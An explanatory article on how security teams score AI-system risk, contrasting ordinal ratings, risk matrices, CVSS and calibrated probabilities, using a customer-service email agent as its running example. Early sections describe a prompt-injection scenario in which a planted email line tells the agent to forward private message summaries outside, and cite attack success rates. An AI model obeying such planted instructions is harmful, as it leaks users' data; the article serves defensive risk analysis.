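# Ordinal scores and calibrated risk estimates for the security of AI systems

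## Scores, probabilities and residual risk

Security teams use numbers to describe how likely an attack on a computer system is to succeed and how much harm it would cause. Some of these numbers are scores, which rank systems or flaws by level of concern. Others are estimates of probability or financial loss, which a team can later check against events. A rating of 7 out of 10 and a probability of 70% support different decisions, even though they look similar.

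Suppose a company wants to connect an AI agent to its customer-service mailbox. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. This agent would read messages from outside the company, look up earlier correspondence and send replies without a person approving each one. The security team must decide whether to allow this, which permissions to give the agent, how much to spend on defences, and whether the company can accept the remaining risk.

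The main worry is prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, count it among the top security risks for AI agents. In the mailbox, it could be an ordinary-looking complaint with a line telling the agent to summarise recent private messages and forward the summary to an outside address. *LivePI* (2026) tests attacks with this goal and others, such as switching off a firewall. The attacks succeeded in between one (2%) and ten (20%) of its 50 email cases, depending on the model that ran the agent.

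A system's attack surface consists of the inputs and interfaces through which an attacker can reach it. For this agent, that means mainly the inbox, since anyone can write to it, but also any attachment or linked page the agent opens. A system's blast radius is the harm it could do once compromised, given what it can access. The agent's blast radius is large if it can search five years of correspondence and write to any address, and much smaller if it can see only the current thread and reply only to the sender. Controls are measures meant to make an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. A filter that screens incoming mail for planted instructions is meant to reduce the likelihood of success, and a rule that restricts recipients is meant to reduce the harm.

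Inherent risk is the risk before anyone takes controls into account. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls working as they do in practice. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines residual risk more loosely. One definition is the portion of risk remaining after an organisation has applied security measures, and another is the risk remaining after it has documented and performed its responses. A company could read either definition as permission to record a lower residual risk on the day it installs a filter, even if the filter catches nothing and the agent's residual risk still equals its inherent risk.

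### Scales and the arithmetic they permit

The team's quickest method is to rate the agent, say 4 out of 5 for attack surface and 3 out of 5 for blast radius. How the team can properly use these scores depends on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes a user can make to the numbers without losing the information they record. Three of its four types matter here; the lowest, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts.

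| Scale | What the numbers record | Change that loses nothing | Arithmetic it permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Ranking, medians, percentiles | Hardness of minerals; low, medium, high |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Also differences and means | Temperature in Celsius; calendar dates |
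| Ratio | Order, differences and distance from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios and products | Counts, lengths, sums of money |

The ordinal row omits the mean because relabelling the ranks can reverse a comparison of means. Suppose one department has three agents with risk ratings of 2, 2 and 5, and another has three with ratings of 3, 3 and 4. The means are 3.0 and 3.3, so the second department looks worse. An ordinal scale allows the top rank to be relabelled from 5 to 10, because the order stays the same. This raises the first department's mean to 4.7 and makes it look worse than the second, although the agents have not changed. The medians, 2 and 3, keep their order under both labellings.

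Ordinal scores can't be meaningfully multiplied either. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, proposes relabelling the ranks with letters and then asking what B times C would mean. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, similarly argues that nobody would try to multiply "high risk" by "low severity", but that the operation seems plausible once the words are replaced with 3 and 1. Risk matrices, which combine a likelihood rank with an impact rank, often rely on this multiplication, and mathematicians have proved limits on how well the matrices can order risks.

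Stevens allowed averages of ranks "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, but he warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. That is a fair defence of many security scores. A sum of ranks may well put the email agent in a sensible place among the company's other systems, and a team can check this by comparing the order with later incidents. But the sum cannot give meaning to the gap between a score of 6 and a score of 8.

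NIST calls an assessment quantitative when its values keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, and semi-quantitative when it uses bins, scales or representative numbers whose meaning does not carry over. The FAIR Institute, which has an interest in the matter because it promotes the financial modelling of cyber risk, objected in *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* that a NIST draft seemed to count semi-quantitative methods as quantitative. According to a footnote in NIST's guide to risk assessments, quoted in the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, the guide's "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, and has no strict statistical sense.

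### Calibration and discrimination

Krisper lists probabilities among the ratio scales. A 20% chance is twice a 10% chance, and a team can multiply either by a loss in dollars. But the product is only as reliable as the probability, and the usual test of a probability is calibration. Estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

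Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to grade such forecasts while working at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together and therefore runs from 0 to 2.)

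Suppose the security team forecasts each of ten agents' chance of suffering a successful prompt injection within a year, then waits a year. The figures are invented.

| Forecast | Agents | Attack succeeded | Sum of squared gaps | Forecast after squaring | New sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.928 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.928 |
| **Brier score** | 10 | 5 | **0.16** | | **0.186** |

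In the upper row, the four uncompromised agents contribute 0.2² = 0.04 each and the compromised one contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 0.80. The lower row also totals 0.80, with the outcomes reversed. Dividing the combined 1.60 by the ten agents gives 0.16. The forecasts match the observed frequencies of one in five and four in five, but ten agents are far too few to establish calibration.

Discrimination is the ability to rank riskier items above safer ones, and it is separate from calibration. The last two columns show how forecasts can keep the same discrimination while their calibration gets much worse. Squaring every probability leaves the order of the agents unchanged, so a team that works down the list from the top would do the same work in the same sequence. But the agents in the upper row now have a forecast of 4% and suffered successful attacks at a rate of 20%, five times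 as high, while the forecast for the lower row is off by only a fifth. No single correction factor fixes both. Anyone who set aside money based on the squared figures would hold much too little for the agents that looked safest.

A forecast can also match the overall frequency without helping the team choose where to start. Forecasting 0.5 for all ten agents would do this, with a Brier score of 0.25. Brier recommended forecasting the long-run average to forecasters with no skill at telling one occasion from another. They get a better score that way than by forecasting only zeros and ones.

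His own data include a series of 85 rain forecasts that distinguished wetter occasions from drier ones but were poorly calibrated. Rain followed about 7% of the forecasts in the lowest band and about half of those in the highest, where the forecaster had given it a chance of 80% or more. Meteorologists still assess these qualities separately, and Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* treats accuracy, reliability (the field's word for calibration) and discrimination as distinct topics.

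Stevens wrote that if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares its values, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring probabilities does not change their order, so a team that uses them only to sort its worklist is using them as ordinal scores.

### What a team can know about a control

Evidence about defences against prompt injection usually comes as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a defined test that reach the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections into documents that language models process for industrial tasks, and 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%) succeeded. The rate excludes another 150 runs that contained no attack. It ranged from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for two other tasks, so the overall figure depends on the mix of tasks and attacks that the testers chose.

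Risk also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published in November 2025 for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in coding environments. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A stranger can send the mailbox agent a hundred emails at almost no cost, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk from that attacker.

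A report could claim that the agent's mail filter exists, that it is strong, or that it cut successful attacks by a measured amount. An auditor can check whether the filter exists by looking at the configuration, but this does not show whether it has any effect. As Jansen of NIST observed in Route Fifty's *How to measure security?* (2009), an organisation can implement a security measure correctly and still find it ineffective.

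Asserted control strength is a rating that rests on documents, claims or judgement, such as "the filter is strong" or "controls: 4 out of 5". Such ratings may reflect real expertise, but they change the final score even when they are wrong, and sometimes when they accurately describe something other than the risk. Krisper gives the example of an engineering method in which a better rating for detecting a fault considerably lowers the risk number, although the hazard is unchanged. For the email agent, detection would help if someone could stop the outgoing message in time. If the alert arrived the next morning, the attacker would already have the customer's data.

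Measured control strength is the change in attack success or loss observed when a control is tested or used. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that 73.2% of attacks succeeded with no defence. A content filter reduced the rate to 41.0%, adding guardrails in the prompt reduced it to 23.4%, and the complete set of layers reduced it to 8.7%. A rating of "strong" could cover any of the three defended results. Only a measured change bears directly on residual risk, because it shows what attackers can still do with the control in place.

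A measured success rate is still not a measure of residual risk. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a "residual injection success rate" of 4.2% against a baseline of 31.2%. The term could be mistaken for residual risk, but the 4.2% does not account for how often attackers will try or how much harm a success would do. In both papers, the people who ran the test had also designed the defence. The attacks that got through in the 2025 paper were sophisticated ones, while those in the 2026 paper had unfamiliar structures or were adapted to evade the checks. An attacker who learns which kinds work will send only those, and the success rate the company then faces could be well above the test average.

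The value of a defence also depends on how harm adds up across successful attacks. Suppose 100 injection emails a year reach an agent, and the 2025 figures hold for it. The full defence would cut the expected number of successes from about 73 to about 9. If each success leaks one customer's message, the harm falls in proportion. But if the first success leaks the whole mailbox, nine successes are almost as harmful as 73, and the company would do better to limit how much a single success can leak.

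### Which number for which decision

Triage, deciding what to look at first, requires only a ranking, so ordinal scores work well for it if the ranking is roughly right. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a published software flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. People can follow a rule based on severity scores without knowing the chance of an attack. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agency that must patch flaws with a severity score of 10 on its critical systems within 14 days.

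If the same people apply the same scale to two agents, an ordinal score can show which ranks higher, but not by how much. Attack success rates from a single test can show the size of the difference within that test, so the spread from 2% to 20% in *LivePI* is useful to a team choosing a model for its mailbox. Comparisons between companies are harder because, as Jansen pointed out, the same platform, holding equally sensitive data, could be adequate for one organisation and inadequate for another.

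Deciding how much to spend on security requires comparing the price of a control with the amount of risk it removes, and ranks cannot provide that amount. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, analysts estimate a 70% chance that a hacking group targets a health records system and a 30% chance that it then succeeds, so the chance of a breach is 21%. A breach would cost $1.3 million if the data are destroyed and $2.5 million if they leak, so the expected loss is between $273,000 and $525,000. A control that halved the group's chance of success would halve the expected loss, so it would be worth $136,500 to $262,500.

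The example also has a common weakness. The 70% rests on the analysts' beliefs about the group, with no record of how earlier forecasts turned out and no stated period for the forecast, so it looks like a calibrated estimate but lacks the evidence for one. NIST has acknowledged elsewhere that organisations often compare costs and risk reductions on a "best guess". Quinn and colleagues accept that a cheap and accurate qualitative analysis may be the right choice for some organisations, but warn that an analysis without supporting data is little more than a guess. Writing the guess as a probability at least lets someone check it later.

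Whether to accept a risk depends on how much risk remains after controls are applied. NIST's *Acceptable Risk* entry defines acceptable risk as a level of residual risk within the organisation's appetite and tolerance. In the procedure of Quinn and colleagues, the team compares its exposure with the tolerance and may accept the risk if the exposure is within it. Most of their sample tolerances are stated in measurable units. For example, a retailer's regional managers may permit website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. For the email agent, the equivalent might be a 1% chance per year that any customer's messages reach an outsider. The team can't compare a risk score of 6 out of 10 or a filter rating of 4 out of 5 with that tolerance.

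The company also needs to renew its acceptance of the risk, because attackers change their methods and the company changes the agent's permissions. Quinn and colleagues want each control to come with indicators of whether it still keeps the risk within bounds. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) helps organisations develop measures of whether their existing controls are adequate. For the mailbox, one such indicator could be the share of planted test injections that get past the filter each month.

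## Risk matrices and the arithmetic of ranks

A risk matrix is a grid with ranks of likelihood along one side and ranks of impact along the other. An assessor chooses a rank from each side and reads a colour or score from the cell where they meet. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, green usually means that a risk is acceptable, yellow that it should be monitored and reduced if possible, and red that it requires mitigation. Teams use matrices to rank hazards and to justify what they propose to do about them. Pickering, in *Risk Matrices*, mentions that teams also rate a risk again after adding a control and present the new rating as the residual risk.

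Each rank in a risk matrix needs a definition. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which sorts likelihoods into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the previous one, while the register's impact categories are only ranked in order. According to JPT, no scientific method exists for choosing such ranges, and many practitioners copy them from their company's guidance.

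In a smaller, three-by-three matrix, probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and a loss of 1 is the largest the team considers. The boundaries between ranks fall at 1/3 and 2/3 on both scales, and the score is the product of the two ranks.

| | Loss rank 1 | Loss rank 2 | Loss rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability rank 3** | 3 (green) | 6 (yellow) | 9 (red) |
| **Probability rank 2** | 2 (green) | 4 (yellow) | 6 (yellow) |
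| **Probability rank 1** | 1 (green) | 2 (green) | 3 (green) |

### How the order goes wrong

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined mathematically how well risk matrices rank risks in order of their quantitative size. The comparison assumes that each risk has a true probability and a true loss, and that their product is the right measure of its size. Cox also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

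One of his findings is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. In the middle cell of the small matrix, the product of probability and loss can range from 0.11 to 0.44. Wolters Kluwer gives an example from aviation, where an international severity table has no category for an accident that kills one or two people. An assessor has to put such an accident in the top category, with the loss of a whole aircraft and mass casualties. Range compression requires no special assumption about how risks are distributed, because any scale with few ranks has to group unequal risks.

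Ranking errors follow from it. The cell scoring 6 at the top of the middle column covers products from 0.22 to 0.67, which overlaps with the range of the middle cell. A risk in the lower-scoring cell can therefore be the larger one:

| Probability | Loss | Probability × loss | Ranks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 3 and 2 | 6 |

The first risk is almost 1.8 times as large as the second, but its score is a third lower. The second risk's probability is 0.03 higher, which crosses a boundary and adds a rank. Its loss is 0.30 lower but still falls within the middle band, so its loss rank is the same.

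Krisper retells an example from Cox, based on a US military safety standard, in which the error is bigger. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the ten-pound leak ranks as the higher risk because it is more severe. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one. The ranking misses this because both leaks are in the same frequency category, even though the small one happens 840 times as often.

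Cox calls the third problem poor resolution. He writes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. This figure depends on how the hazards are distributed. If probability and loss are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then for about 32% of random pairs of risks in the small matrix, comparing their cells shows with certainty which risk is larger. Comparing only their colours does so for about 12% of pairs, because only a red risk and a green risk can be ranked with certainty.

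At a minimum, every risk in a matrix's top category (red) should be larger than every risk in its bottom one (green). Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through the proofs, quotes Cox's name for this requirement, "weak consistency". The requirement rules out any layout in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one, because risks just either side of the edge can be equally large. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) lists two further axioms. Small changes in probability or impact should not move a risk from red to green, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as possible.

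The small matrix satisfies weak consistency, because no red risk has a product below 0.44 and no green risk has one above 0.33. It still ranks some green risks below smaller yellow ones. A risk with a probability of 0.90 and a loss of 0.33 has a product of 0.30 and is green, while one with a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 0.35 has a product of 0.12 and is yellow. Many published matrices do worse. JPT reports that most of the papers examined coloured cells inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

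Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the frequency and severity of risks are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier events tend to be milder. It can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose the team uses the small matrix to score risks whose probability and loss always add up to 0.5. A risk with probability 0.25 and loss 0.25 has a product of 0.0625 and scores 1, while a risk with probability 0.40 and loss 0.10 has a product of 0.04 but scores 2. Whenever two of these risks have different scores, the larger risk has the lower score, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly.

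This reversal requires a strong correlation in a part of the grid where the cell boundaries are badly placed. When frequency and severity are independent and evenly spread, the scores are right on average, with a mean product of 0.25 in the middle cell and 0.42 in the cell above it. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as saying that matrices can be very useful when frequency and severity rise together. A security team can't assume that they do. It is sensible to give the fewest permissions to the AI agents that strangers can reach most easily, but doing so creates a negative correlation between the chance of an attack and the harm it could do.

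Cox's remaining criticisms concern the people who use matrices, who can give the same risk different or even opposite ratings. Krisper finds an example in a car-safety standard, where one exposure rank covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear which rank fits a situation that arises six times a year, and the choice can be expensive because moving a borderline product down one safety class can halve the development effort. Assessors of the customer-service mailbox agent face the same difficulty. One might rate the chance that a single email hijacks the agent and choose "low", while another rates the chance over a year of email and chooses "high".

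Cox also argues that the categories cannot guide the allocation of money, a limit they share with other ordinal scores.

### Relabelling the ranks

Relabelling the ranks reversed the comparison of two departments' average ratings, and it can also test a product of ranks. Krisper lists several numberings in use for a five-level scale, which run from 1 to 5, from 0 to 4, from −2 to 2, or from 1 to 16 by doubling at each step. All of them keep the levels in order, but their products behave very differently. On the scale from 0 to 4, a risk with the lowest likelihood scores zero however severe it is. On the scale from −2 to 2, two "very low" ratings multiply to 4, the same as two "very high" ones.

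The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) uses a product of four ratings:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and autonomy is how far the system can act without human approval. Permission covers what the system can read, change or run. Impact is the greatest plausible harm from a single failure, much like the blast radius. The Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, starts from the worst that could happen if the system fails or someone misuses it, so the formula has no factor for the likelihood of an attack.

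The document is inconsistent about its scale. Its prose describes a five-point scale for each factor, but its scoring table has three levels, low (1), medium (2) and high (3). Its example of a high-risk system, an agent that can change access rules in a live environment, is rated 3, 2, 3 and 3. The printed score is 48, but the product is 54, and no four ratings from the table multiply to 48. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview published two weeks earlier, also gives 48.

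*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, a third-party page from the Delegation Risk Framework, describes the Alliance's method with ratings from 1 to 4 and places scores of 1–6 in the low tier, 7–24 in the medium tier and 25 or more in the high tier. The Alliance defines its low, medium and high tiers by the severity of the consequences and sets no score boundaries, so a company that adopts the page's cut-offs is not following the Alliance's published method.

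In the table, the first two systems have ratings on a four-level scale and the last two on the Alliance's three-level scale. The relabelling test gives the same result on both scales.

| Ratings | Original labels | Product | New labels | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 64 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 32 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 1, 2, 5 | 25 |
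| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 16 | 1, 2, 5 | 16 |

Both rankings flip, although the systems and the order of the ratings are unchanged. The original labels would be defensible if they matched the real sizes of the steps, so that moving autonomy from low to medium doubled the risk and moving it from medium to high raised it by only half. This could be true, but it is a claim about AI systems, and the Alliance offers no evidence for it.

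The same problem affects its advice on controls. The Alliance writes that small improvements to guardrails or permissions can "materially compress" total risk because the model is multiplicative. If a company narrows the example agent's permissions and lowers that rating from 3 to 2, the score falls by a third, from 54 to 36. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, it would fall by 60%. Narrower permissions probably do make the agent safer, but the size of the drop in the score comes from the labels, not from any test of the agent.

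The factors also overlap. The Alliance tells assessors to judge impact "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", so a broad permission can raise both the permission rating and the impact rating, and multiplying them counts it twice. Krisper's related warning about correlated factors is that two scales that always move together provide no more information than one.

Some of the Alliance's other advice guards against these problems. It recommends keeping the four ratings and the reasons for them, because two vendors with the same score can have very different kinds of risk. From the ratings, a team can still see that one agent is highly autonomous with narrow access while another is middling on everything. The reasons also matter when comparing agents. The Alliance gives an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as an example of low risk, provided it is tightly sandboxed, because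 the user would probably notice a bad draft. That reason doesn't apply to the customer-service agent, which sends its replies without approval.

### A residual risk of 5 out of 64

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases AI models, uses a product of ratings to estimate the effect of its controls. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard from 1 to 64:

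Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Likelihood has four ranks, numbered 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of a rating for how long the harm lasts and a rating for how suddenly it begins. Observability is the sum of a rating for how hard the hazard is to detect and a rating for how hard it is to predict. Each of these four ratings can be 0.5, 1 or 2, so severity and observability both run from 1 to 4, and the largest product of the three scores is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

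The severity rating leaves out the amount of harm. Permanently and instantly losing one customer's message would get the maximum of 4, the same as losing every message in the company that way. Under observability, a hazard can score lower because it is easy to spot, even when nobody could stop it in time. Krisper found the same weakness in an engineering method that gives credit for detection.

The template in the NVIDIA framework applies the method to a model that could spread disinformation. The initial score is 49, and three controls bring the "residual risk" down to 5. Blocking toxic prompts reduces likelihood, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and an invisible watermark makes the output easier to detect.

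No combination of the published ratings gives a score of 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and the three controls can lower that to 5 only if blocking toxic prompts cuts likelihood from the highest rank to the lowest, which is a strong claim for a filter. The content filter tested in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* cut the success rate of a different kind of attack by less than half. The NVIDIA figures may only be placeholders that show how to fill in the form, but a team that filled it in this way would record a drop in risk of about 90% based only on asserting that its controls are strong.

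Simkin and colleagues write that the relative level of perceived risk across models is more useful than the exact quantity of each risk, which provides little insight. This is a reasonable way to treat ordinal scores, but it is harder to reconcile with a column headed "residual risk", which readers may take for an amount that the company can accept or reject.

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, examined twelve companies' safety frameworks. Under the criteria in its report, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company should state the largest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then set measurable thresholds for its controls and use a risk model to justify why meeting them keeps residual risk below that limit. NVIDIA's hazard score does not meet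 this standard, since a 5 is neither a probability nor an amount of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. The median for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17%, and a company that adopted the best practice found on each criterion would have reached only 39%. These percentages are weighted judgements about documents, so they measure companies' written commitments, not the safety of their models.

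NVIDIA's preliminary assessment rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, then takes the highest of the three ratings instead of multiplying them. An independent committee must approve a model rated 5, and the head of the business unit must approve a model rated 4. Relabelling the levels would not change which rating is highest, as long as all three scales get the same new labels. The rule treats a 4 for autonomy as deserving the same scrutiny as a 4 for intended use, which NVIDIA can decide as a matter of policy.

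### How people read a matrix

The main argument for matrices is that they suit how people work. A group can fill one in during a meeting, with little data, and disagreement over a cell can reveal that two people had different events in mind. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use matrices this way, to help them think through outcomes and mitigations. They add that most of the theoretical criticism concerns matrices with numerical axes, and that little research covers the merits of more qualitative ones.

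Their own two experiments tested how well members of the public could read a matrix that someone else had filled in. In the first, 1,426 people in the UK saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, one with square cells, one with cells that grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight basic questions about facts such as the likelihood of a risk, and another 18 that required comparisons, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced more.

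People did well on the basic questions in every format, with averages between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8. The comparisons were much harder. Readers of the standard matrix averaged 7.6 out of 18 and readers of the text 7.2, a difference too small to rule out chance. Only readers of the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than readers of the text, and they averaged only 7.75.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the axes. Half of the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups learned that each level was five times as large as the one before. The average comparison score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the fivefold ones. The group with the fivefold labels still scored higher after the researchers removed the questions that asked how many times larger one risk was than another, which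 people could answer by reading those labels.

The labels mattered more than the matrix format. With fivefold labels and a separate key, people who read text averaged 10.9 on the comparison questions, slightly above the 10.3 for the standard matrix. But across all versions, people who used the standard matrix scored higher than those who read text on the basic and comparison questions combined, by 14.0 to 12.9 out of 24.

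These results give some support for using matrices, but the participants saw only one or two risks at a time and most were not risk professionals. The experiments also tested comprehension, so they do not show whether teams make better decisions with matrices. They suggest that ordinary rank numbers mislead readers when the intervals they represent are unequal.

Multiplying ordinal scores can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step up the scale makes likelihood or impact five times larger. A risk at likelihood level 5 and impact level 1 is then 625 × 1 = 625 units, while one at levels 2 and 3 is 5 × 25 = 125. Multiplying the level numbers gives 5 and 6, which ranks the smaller risk higher. Adding them gives 6 and 5, the correct order, because levels separated by equal ratios work like logarithms. Addition is therefore sound only if the team has evidence that every step on both axes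 multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

### When a matrix is safe to use

Krisper concludes that people should avoid risk matrices altogether and work with quantitative ranges. Cox's abstract recommends only caution and careful explanations of the judgements embedded in a matrix. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods too can leave out an important factor, and a team with no data would have to guess the ranges.

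A matrix reliably orders two risks when one ranks higher than the other on every factor. If the assessors have ranked both correctly, that risk has the higher probability and the larger loss, so the product of the two must also be larger, whatever numbers are assigned to the ranks. A tie on one factor removes this guarantee. In the worked example of an inversion, the risk that scored 6 had the higher probability rank and the same loss rank as the other, but it was the smaller risk because the other's loss was much larger within that shared rank.

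With four factors, such clear cases are less common. Suppose every combination of the Alliance's three levels were equally likely. One system would rate at least as high as the other on every factor, and higher on at least one, in only about 37% of random pairs. In about 62%, each system would rate higher on at least one factor, and a team free to relabel each factor separately could give either system the higher score. (The remaining 1% or so have identical ratings.) In practice the share of clear cases may be larger, because agents with more autonomy often also have broader permissions.

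A security team can therefore use a matrix for a first pass and save detailed estimates for pairs of systems where each ranks higher on some factor. If the customer-service agent outranks an internal search tool on every factor, the team should review the agent first. If the agent is more exposed than a payroll agent but has access to less, the team should estimate the probability and the loss for both before deciding which to review first.

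## Severity scores and exploit forecasts for software vulnerabilities

A team that scores its AI agents rarely has a record of later attacks to check the scores against. Such records exist for flaws in ordinary software because security companies run sensors around the world that log attempts to exploit those flaws. Researchers have used these logs to compare a severity score based on expert judgement with a forecast based on data.

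Publicly disclosed flaws normally receive an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a forecast of roughly 66,000 new entries for 2026, more than 46% above the original forecast, partly because AI tools help people find flaws. Companies fix only some of the flaws that affect them. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which found that the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws per month.

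The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit, publishes two systems that help companies choose which vulnerabilities to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely it is to be exploited.

### From judgements to a CVSS score

An assessor scores a flaw with CVSS 4.0 by answering eleven multiple-choice questions, which Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists. Five concern how easy the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can attack over a network or needs closer access, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on particular conditions, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to take part. For the other six, which concern harm, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and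 availability as high, low or none, first in the vulnerable system and then in other systems. There are 104,976 possible combinations of answers.

CVSS 3.1, which is still common, gives each answer a number and combines the numbers with a formula. Version 4.0 sorts related answers into six sets and gives each set a level. The six levels form a "MacroVector", which a lookup table converts to a score, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains. FIRST built the table by asking experts to compare the severity of representative combinations. It used their comparisons to rank the MacroVectors, then spread the ranking over the scale from 0 to 10, with small adjustments for differences within each MacroVector.

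A CVSS 4.0 score is therefore ordinal by construction. The implementation by CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, returns only a category, such as medium (4.0–6.9), high (7.0–8.9) or critical (9.0–10.0).

The eleven answers produce the Base score. An assessor can refine it with Threat metrics, which reflect what attackers are doing, and Environmental metrics, which reflect the organisation's own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification sets any of these left blank to the most severe values. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the Base score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes Base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding the other metrics.

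Many teams see only the Base score because it is the only part that NIST distributes at scale, as Jacobs and colleagues pointed out. Official rules also rely on severity. Cyber Essentials, a British security standard, requires organisations to fix any flaw scoring 7 or above within 14 days, according to *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"* (Heaton, 2026).

### How EPSS produces a forecast

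FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an EPSS score of 0.10 as a 10% chance of observing exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues count any attempt that sensors record, wherever it happens, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that a particular company has a 10% chance of being attacked, let alone breached.

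The first version of EPSS forecast whether a flaw would be exploited in the year after its publication. Members of FIRST's working group found this impractical because they plan their fixes for the next patching cycle. Version 2 therefore shortened the forecast period to 30 days.

To build version 3, Jacobs and colleagues started with sensor records from four organisations (Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise). For each flaw and each day, they entered a 1 if any of the four had reported an attempt to exploit it and a 0 otherwise. The records run from July 2016 to December 2022 and contain 6.4 million flaw-day pairs with a reported attempt. They cover 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of the 192,035 published by then.

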